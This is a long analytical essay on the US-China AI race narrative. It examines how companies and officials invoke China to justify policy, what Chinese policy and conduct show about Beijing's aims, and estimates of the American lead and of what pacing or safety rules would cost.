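The first of the ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The commission defines AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which describes something much closer to superintelligence.

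All 12 commissioners approved the report, after six hearings with 59 witnesses on subjects ranging from emerging technologies to consumer goods and the Middle East. They wrote that China aims to displace the United States as the leading global power, but their findings on AI were more modest. The chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* describes rapid Chinese advances in AI and military uses of it, with "mixed success" across key aspects of the competition. These findings show that China is a serious competitor, but a crash programme to reach AGI first would need a stronger reason, such as evidence that China was trying to do the same.

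One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. His interest does not explain why the other 11 commissioners agreed. The same report also recommended better enforcement of export controls, and the commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* begins with a plan for a single agency to combat Chinese evasion of those controls.

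### Freedom from regulation

Under Trump, officials increasingly used the competition as a reason not to regulate. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four aims: to make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias and help workers. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

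The American Bazaar also quotes Vance as saying that "some authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. His speech therefore called for both fewer rules on AI companies and tighter security around what they make.

The White House then invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) submitted five, and used China to justify each of them:

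- **State laws.** Companies would work with the federal government voluntarily and in return get relief from state rules, including rules on the safety of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.
- **Exports.** Washington would keep advanced chips from China and promote American AI almost everywhere else, so that other countries did not build on Chinese systems.
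- **Copyright.** Developers could train models on copyrighted work without paying, because Chinese developers would do so anyway.
- **Infrastructure.** Tax credits, loans and government guarantees would support data centres, since investors might otherwise put their money into projects backed by China.
- **Government use.** Agencies would buy AI faster and fund special models for national security, to match China's plans for its own officials and armed forces.

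The weakest of these arguments concerns copyright. OpenAI wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost free use of copyrighted material. It did not estimate what licences would cost or how long they would take to obtain. In the same document, it judged DeepSeek's R1 to be at best level with several American models, so it is hard to see why one added expense would decide the race. Trump made a similar argument when he presented the finished plan. According to Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, in *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*, he said that developers could not pay for everything used to train their models and that China was not doing so.

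One of OpenAI's principles of "democratic AI" was that governments must not use AI to amass power and control their citizens. But its proposals for federal agencies were about adopting AI sooner, and included no new limits on how the agencies could use it.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) asked for several of the same things: a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models, access to copyrighted material and help with energy supplies. It relied much less on China. It named the country in a passage on patents, warning that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could block American developers. Google's summary of the submission mentions a "global AI competition" but not China. Competition with China was evidently a useful argument for these policies, but companies would have wanted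 them anyway.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Google and OpenAI had wanted a federal framework to replace state rules, but the provision didn't include one. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, argued that "uncoordinated state laws" would slow innovation and let China surge ahead. The House passed the bill by one vote. Amodei opposed the ban, though he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

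In the Senate vote, almost all senators chose to leave the states free to regulate, despite having heard the argument about China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was therefore exaggerating when she told Transformer that one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

The AI Action Plan followed three weeks later. Its first sentence describes a race for "global dominance", and it tells federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state regulation, speed up construction of data centres and buy more AI, above all for the military. It also provides for stricter enforcement of chip controls and federal testing of frontier models for national-security risks. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European research centre CERRE, observes that the federal government now seeks influence over every layer of the AI industry in the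 name of beating China, which brings American policy closer to China's. Meanwhile, California and New York have passed their own AI laws.

The plan may also have weakened advocates of caution in China. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Opposed policies with the same rival

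Companies with conflicting interests drew different lessons from China in the spring of 2025. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compares their submissions and finds that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to defend policies they already wanted. Meta, which gives its models away, said that export controls on open models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test new models quickly, including American ones.

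The sharpest conflict is over chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei says such sales are "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, thinks the most advanced chips should stay controlled but sees an opportunity to spread American technology. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to having China learn to make its own.

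Transformer relates this dispute to beliefs about AGI. If AGI is near and the first country to reach it gains lasting dominance, every chip sold to China is dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For those who agree, winning mostly means getting more of the world to use American products. Phenomenal World (2025) adds a commercial reason for the change, arguing that American technology companies had earned as much as they could under the controls and wanted foreign customers.

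The military version of the argument is older. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest wins. He also said that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That figure can hardly describe total investment, since later figures that Abiri cites show far more private investment in the United States. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

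Each policy needs a further claim before competition with China counts in its favour.

| Policy | Advocates who cite China | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer state AI laws | OpenAI, American Edge Project | The laws cost American developers enough time to affect the lead |
| Federal testing of models | Anthropic | Officials can act on what the tests find, even when the developer is abroad |
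| Strict chip controls | Anthropic | China cannot soon make or smuggle enough chips of its own |
| Chip sales to China | Nvidia, David Sacks | Keeping China dependent is worth more than the computing power it gains |
| Free release of models | Meta | America gains more from foreign users than China gains from copying |
| Public support for data centres | OpenAI | Private investors would not build enough without it |
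| More military AI contracts | Palantir, Scale AI | Lack of money, and not unreliable technology, is what holds the armed forces back |

Researchers could investigate all the claims in the last column, and none of them follows from China being a rival. Someone can therefore accept the rivalry and consistently reject any of these policies.

### Studies of the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the narrative of an AI race with China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He compares how American officials and companies talk about a race and how Chinese sources describe AI development. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to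 AGI is mainly between American companies. He also says that many who promote the story gain from it through investments and looser rules.

In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors extended this work to the political influence of technology companies and investors in Washington. Their study traces the narrative through export controls, military partnerships and deregulation, and much of Transformer's history draws on it. The history uses advertisements, testimony, submissions and records of who funded or employed whom. It identifies influential networks under both Biden and Trump. Schmidt and research groups with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped shape Biden's policy of withholding chips from China. Several of Trump's advisers came from Scale AI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or the circle of the investor Peter Thiel.

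Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

These studies are good evidence of who used the argument and what they wanted, but weaker evidence that lobbying produced the policies. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, weeks before the companies sent in their proposals, and OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from him. The companies were partly repeating what the White House had already said. The studies also overlap, since Transformer's editor is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so they are closer to one line of research than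 to several independent confirmations.

### How much self-interest matters

A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. In the missile gap debate, the most accurate estimates also came from military services that stood to benefit from them. Tests show how good Chinese models are, whatever OpenAI stands to gain. A speaker's interest matters more when others have to take the claim on trust, as with Altman's story about a secret Chinese project.

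Some people and companies also make the argument against their own commercial interest. Su accepts controls on the best chips her company makes. Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, losing their business, though it also benefits commercially from the chip controls it supports. Biden's officials seem to have believed what they said, since they also said it in private, where they had little reason to repeat a public slogan. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with them came back to China, and that they were "unusually blunt in private" about it.

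Leopold Aschenbrenner is harder to classify because he profits if people believe his forecast but has also staked money on part of it. Soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

The critics have interests too. More than 400 Hollywood figures signed a submission against weakening copyright, and they would lose income if it were weakened. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Platformer's author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic. Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in it, so having one is not enough reason to dismiss a view.

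A better test is whether people apply the argument consistently. Meta says it wants America to stay ahead of China, but researchers have used its freely available Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta might still be right that open American models do more good than harm, but its submission did not mention this military use. Zuckerberg jogged through Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government two years before he warned senators about Chinese competition. Someone who brings up China only when it suits their business deserves less trust as a witness, but their claim should still be judged on evidence about China.

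## What Chinese policy and conduct show

The argument for acceleration depends on China continuing to advance its AI if the United States slowed down. Many advocates of acceleration also believe that China is racing to AGI, but either claim could be true without the other. China might keep improving its models whatever the United States did, even if it only wanted AI for its factories and hospitals. Or it might be racing out of fear, and stop if the United States did. The evidence concerns both officials in Beijing and the heads of Chinese companies, who do not always want the same things.

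### Plans for wide use

The State Council's 2017 plan, with its goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, is still the founding document of Chinese AI policy. The council called for "deep integration of AI with the economy, society and national defence", in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It openly sought to use AI to increase China's national power and competitiveness. But a state could spread AI through its economy and armed forces without ever building AGI.

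Later policy has put even more weight on using AI. The AI Plus initiative promotes it in industry, farming, health care, education, transport and public services. Adoption in major industries has passed 80%, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), though that number means little unless we know how much use counts as adoption. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure. It reports that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, runs 18 fully automated port terminals and has DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. Robots and ports show how well China spreads automation, but they rarely need a frontier model, so they are weak evidence of what its AI developers are trying to build.

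### Chips that Beijing did not want

A country racing to AGI would presumably put all the computing power it could find into its largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. No Chinese model released by late October 2026 had reached 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

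Much of the reason is a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that computing power was the company's biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price so that DeepSeek would not have to make its own.

Yet Beijing has added to the shortage. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies get approval before buying them. Graylin, writing in 2026, mentions remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. If the Chinese government thought that AGI was near and that the winner would dominate the world, it would hardly hold back chips its best laboratories could use.

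Officials probably wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Relying on these chips slows developers down now but makes it harder to cut off the country's supply later, so it would also suit a government preparing for a long race. Alibaba plans to mass-produce a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, in early 2027 and says customers will be able to link up to 500,000 of them. If such plans succeed, a lack of computing power will no longer be a reason to doubt that China is racing.

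### What the heads of Chinese laboratories want

Some Chinese AI companies do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company puts it ahead of profit, according to a transcript of a meeting in May 2026. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript. Liang thinks current AI mainly lacks the ability to keep learning from experience, as reported in Now Finance's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*. Models with that ability could do more human work and help develop better AI, so that AI research would speed itself up. DeepSeek is staying out of video generation and several other fields to improve its chances of reaching AGI.

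Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, spoke in September 2026 of pursuing superintelligence. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports that he plans a model up to four times as large as the company's current flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba (2026) also announced that Qwen3.8-Max had spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs, raising its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis from 40 to 45 over 33 rounds of experiments. That is far from runaway progress, and Alibaba sells computing power, so it benefits if customers expect AI to keep growing. But the company is working on the kind of self-improvement that people who fear a decisive advantage have in mind.

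Other developers look more like ordinary businesses. Graylin notes that Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on customers' machines, and that MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. He describes companies fighting one another for survival, and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025. He concedes that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it thinks a vital interest is at stake. So far, the pursuit of AGI in China looks like the project of a few companies, as it mostly is in the United States.

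### Copying and military use

Chinese companies have repeatedly released strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, within months of comparable American ones. American companies attribute part of this speed to distillation. Anthropic, for example, has complained about 16 million exchanges with its models. Graylin replies that laboratories everywhere distil one another's models, and that the practice is easier to detect when a model runs on its owner's servers, as the leading American ones do, than when anyone can run it privately. He also points out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. The papers show that Chinese researchers do original work, but not how much any particular model owes to distillation.

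All this is good evidence that Chinese developers are determined to keep up, but weaker evidence that they want to reach AGI first. A company that only wants customers also needs models close to the best, and distillation alone would not take a developer past the model it copies.

Military use is hard to judge from public sources. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian and had little or no connection with the armed forces. But an army can adopt a civilian model after its release, as Chinese military researchers did with Meta's Llama. Military AI gives Americans a reason to worry about China even if nobody there is close to AGI, because weaker systems can improve drones, hacking and intelligence work.

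### Which Chinese rules bind

AI companies in China work under strict rules. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies three sets as the most important, covering recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023). Controlling information is a central aim of all three. The government also reviews models before their public release.

More rules followed in 2026. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (Geopolitechs, 2026) reports that in April ten government agencies issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, within a system that relies mainly on institutions to review themselves. Rules on AI agents and on human-like AI came in July, according to *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026). The privacy association IAPP reported that some major platforms suspended their role-play features while they checked them, so companies evidently take such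 requirements seriously.

Other commitments are looser. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that a new statutory provision, Article 20, requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen security supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is guidance, and the legislature has put a comprehensive AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft.

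China's binding AI rules mainly govern the content models produce for the public and how services treat their users. None limits the capability of the models a company may train. The rules show that Beijing will accept delays to keep political control over what people read, but not that it would accept similar delays to prevent a laboratory from losing control of its own AI.

President Xi Jinping has at least acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. In July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and did not ask anyone to slow down. The speech is not law, but officials use its language.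 Three months later, the commerce ministry justified new export controls with almost the same words about human control.

Xi also celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Xi wants governments to coordinate their rules and technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations. His firm promises, such as 5,000 training places over five years, were to help poorer countries use AI. These would spread Chinese technology and influence but would not restrain anyone's frontier models.

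### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. Of the 23 AI technologies on the list, 6 would face a ban and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans would cover models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that they would also cover AI agents designed for national defence.

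Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the second threshold, among them Alibaba's flagship and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

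These bans and licences were still proposals in mid-November, but a requirement to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Beijing later had the deal reversed.

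The list looks less like an attempt to hoard technology for a race given the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, open-source releases would get licences almost automatically, and foreigners could still use the models through apps and online services. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and loss of control, and that the list is not aimed at any country.

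Outside analysts suspect other motives as well. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, calls the list a new tool for Beijing to control where its exports go. ChinaTalk describes the motive as a mixture of protecting intellectual property and protecting the state. The controls could slow Chinese laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), because the models these laboratories plan to build are well above the size limit. How officials handle licences will be more informative than the draft. If they began refusing permission for open releases of the best models, China would be giving up foreign users to keep its technology at home.

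### Beijing's own rivalry argument

Chinese officials cite the United States to justify their policies, much as American officials cite China. The commerce ministry defended its list partly by pointing out that other major economies control AI exports too. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, argues more bluntly that China used to fear that others would cut off its supply of key technologies and now has leverage of its own. Graylin, who opposes most of the American controls, says they have sped up China's search for substitutes, though its chipmakers remain one or two generations behind.

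The security services use the threat differently. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi* reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new dangers to China's cybersecurity. He also accused "hostile forces" of using AI for propaganda that threatened the country's political system and ideology. Fear of American hacking is reasonable, given what these models can do. But Chen's ministry gains power if people also treat unwelcome opinions as a foreign attack. In July Xi condemned "overstretching" national security in AI, but in October his own ministries cited national security to justify their export list.

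Some Chinese experts argue for restraint for reasons that have little to do with the rivalry. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement in Beijing with Western colleagues. It proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Humans approved Alibaba's recent experiment but, by the company's account, gave very little assistance.

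The case against slowing down is mostly about who would gain. Commentators in Global Times treated American proposals as a way to contain China. A joint slowdown would keep China behind unless the terms let it catch up. American talk of "global dominance" can also make caution harder to defend in China.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, China is aiming at superintelligence or soon will be. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to make an enormous effort once it understood the stakes. Liang's and Wu's statements support this reading, as does the speed with which Chinese companies follow American ones. Rendall and colleagues do not share this view, but they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 on growing talk of superintelligence in China.

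Graylin, Chan, Triolo, and Klaassen and McDonald think China mainly wants AI to be widely used. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of the race narrative is in line with this reading, and the AI Plus initiative and the limits on H200 purchases are the best evidence for it. This reading fits what the government has done better than the first one does, but it does not describe DeepSeek or Alibaba well. China's aims could also change, especially if American conduct provoked it into racing.

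The clearest sign of such a change would be how the government allocates its scarce chips. A government aiming at superintelligence would concentrate them in one or two laboratories, buy every foreign chip it could get and support a training run of far more than 10²⁶ operations. A government aiming at wide use would keep spreading them among many companies and industries, and might continue to reject foreign chips to help its own chipmakers. Outsiders could observe some of this through chip sales and data-centre construction, though a secret project would be harder to find.

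Even proof that China wants AI to be widely used would not settle whether it would keep developing AI during an American slowdown. Its factories and hospitals would go on adopting AI, and Liang would presumably still want AGI. The most direct test would be an American slowdown long enough for Chinese developers to run out of American advances to copy. If they then kept improving at the same rate, advocates of acceleration would have been right about them.

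## Measurements of the US lead and of the cost of slowing down

No American slowdown has lasted long enough to run that test, so researchers try to predict its result from the size and causes of the current lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, data and researchers, and how much comes from the United States.

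### How to measure a lead

Researchers usually measure the US lead by how much earlier an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the same method to models that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

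Timing may explain part of the difference. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell a day further behind every day after that. If a company releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind on the day it appears, the company's lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. Measuring on launch day therefore gives an unusually small gap. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model ranked third in the world that month and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

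The size of the measured gap also depends on the test. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites and apps, but Chris McGuire writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

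The gap in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index looks much smaller, at only 2.7%. It is based on user votes on Chatbot Arena, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The percentage means little, because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing which answers users prefer. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The difference can look large on other indexes. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 on an index cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

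A lag in months is easier to interpret, though what it means depends on how fast AI is improving. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take, doubles about every four months. At that rate, if the best American model can do ten-hour tasks, a model seven months behind can do tasks of about three hours.

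All these estimates date models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's average, which makes the true lead about nine months. The size of this correction is a guess, but a chart OpenAI recently published is direct evidence that it should be above zero. The chart shows OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, and includes an internal model ahead of the released GPT-6.2, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

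### From chips to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, bases its estimate on computing power instead of test scores. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* both report the estimate, which has three steps.

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese developers rent abroad.
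2. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead of about 6.5.

The remainder is close to the lag that Epoch AI measures. The last step is the weakest because there is little public evidence on how much distillation helps. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But training a small model on the output of one's own large model is easier than catching up with a rival's best model, whose reasoning the rival tries to hide.

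A simple illustration shows what these figures imply. Assume that the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so that each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25, so

lead without distillation = 3.25 months × log₂(compute ratio).

Under this rule, the 6.5 months that distillation recovers equal two doublings in the number of chips, or four times as many. 80,000 Hours gives the same equivalence, which suggests that IFP used a similar rule.

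The formula can also be used to check Anthropic's claim that tighter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Stopping distillation would give a lead of 13 months at the present ratio of American to Chinese computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, so the lead would be about 18 months if Chinese developers could use only chips made in China. A lead of 24 months would require a ratio of nearly 170, so reaching the top of Anthropic's range would take something more, such as American AI speeding up American research.

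Some observers think IFP overrates distillation. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability. The White House, by contrast, says that Moonshot used illicitly obtained American data and banned American chips in Thailand. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, whose view is closer to IFP's, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. If Interconnects is right, more of China's progress is its own and would continue during an American slowdown.

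### What giving up compute would cost

If American developers halved the compute they use to build new models, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and they would lose 3.25 months. The table extends this illustration to other cuts. Its last two columns are based on different assumptions about distillation, because IFP's estimate is consistent with both a fixed gain of 6.5 months and a gain that is always half the lead.

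| Share of compute given up | Months lost before distillation | Lead left if distillation always recovers 6.5 months | Lead left if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

The assumption in the last column is more plausible when the gap is small, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. On that assumption, American developers could give up three quarters of their compute and still be about three months ahead.

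The illustration assumes a single cut, after which both countries' compute grows at the same rate. If American developers instead froze their compute while Chinese developers kept adding chips, the ratio would keep falling and the lead would eventually disappear. The calculation also treats compute as one national total, although many companies share it, and leaves out any change in export controls. Most importantly, it is based on progress made when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over that work, the same loss of compute could set American developers back further.

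### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two ways the United States might slow down. In the first, the US government or the companies limit inputs to AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the US lead considerably but not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect.

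Chinese developers would also have less to copy. ChinaTalk calls this advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. A follower can distill the leader's models, copy proven methods, steal secrets, and buy training data and practice tasks for models after prices fall. ChinaTalk estimates that without any drafting, China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

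In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but spend longer testing each new model before releasing it. Suppose drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers, and American companies delay every release by six more months. Chinese developers then get new American models to learn from about six months later, so the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change, and might even widen. This works only if the models stay secret until release, because anyone who stole one during the delay could use it before customers could.

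Customers, however, would be using older American models, so new Chinese models would look closer to the frontier and might win some business. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, though not all of it to Chinese competitors. Delaying release would give testers more time to find out whether a model could help hackers, but it would not reduce dangers inside the laboratory. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, it does not slow the growth of capabilities, so it is not pacing. People who mainly fear losing control of AI that improves itself would need the first scenario.

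American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which changes the calculation. Anthropic thinks its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. ChinaTalk doubts the effect will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct hidden reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. A model working on software also has to show the commands it runs, which a competitor can copy and test without seeing the reasoning.

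If the defences hold, Chinese models will probably fall further behind, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of nine months. But their remaining progress will then depend less on what American companies do, so an American slowdown would slow them less than it would with drafting. The US would start the slowdown with a longer lead but lose ground faster. Advocates of pacing who also want to end distillation, as Amodei does, should therefore not count on both the longer lead and the full slowing effect on China.

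### What safety rules would cost

Most safety rules passed so far require much less than a cut in compute. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of these rules, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find. The blog guessed that, of two non-profit testing groups, METR spent about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million, and it allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work itself. It expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1% to that cost.

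According to the blog, people at AI companies said that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the true cost closer to 1%. The blog predicted that safety advocates would next demand outside audits and chips that report their location, which might add another 1%. A 2% loss of compute would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold and, by the formula above, shorten the US lead by about three days.

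Many small rules could still add up. The blog considers a case in which its cost estimate is ten times too low and governments pass ten such rules. If each rule raised the cost of training by 10%, the total would rise 2.6-fold, which by the same formula would mean a delay of about four and a half months. That would be most of the present lead, but a delay that long would require ten rules, each far more expensive than those now in force.

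Rules that make developers wait have a different effect, because developers cannot make up the lost time by spending more. If a law required three months of review before a company could start training a model, the company might lose three months however many chips it had. A review between training and release would have milder effects, like those in ChinaTalk's delay scenario.

### The case from a nine-to-one advantage in compute

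*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American advantage in compute matters more than a few months' lead in models. The essay, published by the research group Forethought in October, puts total American AI compute at about nine times China's. Parrack would deliberately keep research below full speed, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI.

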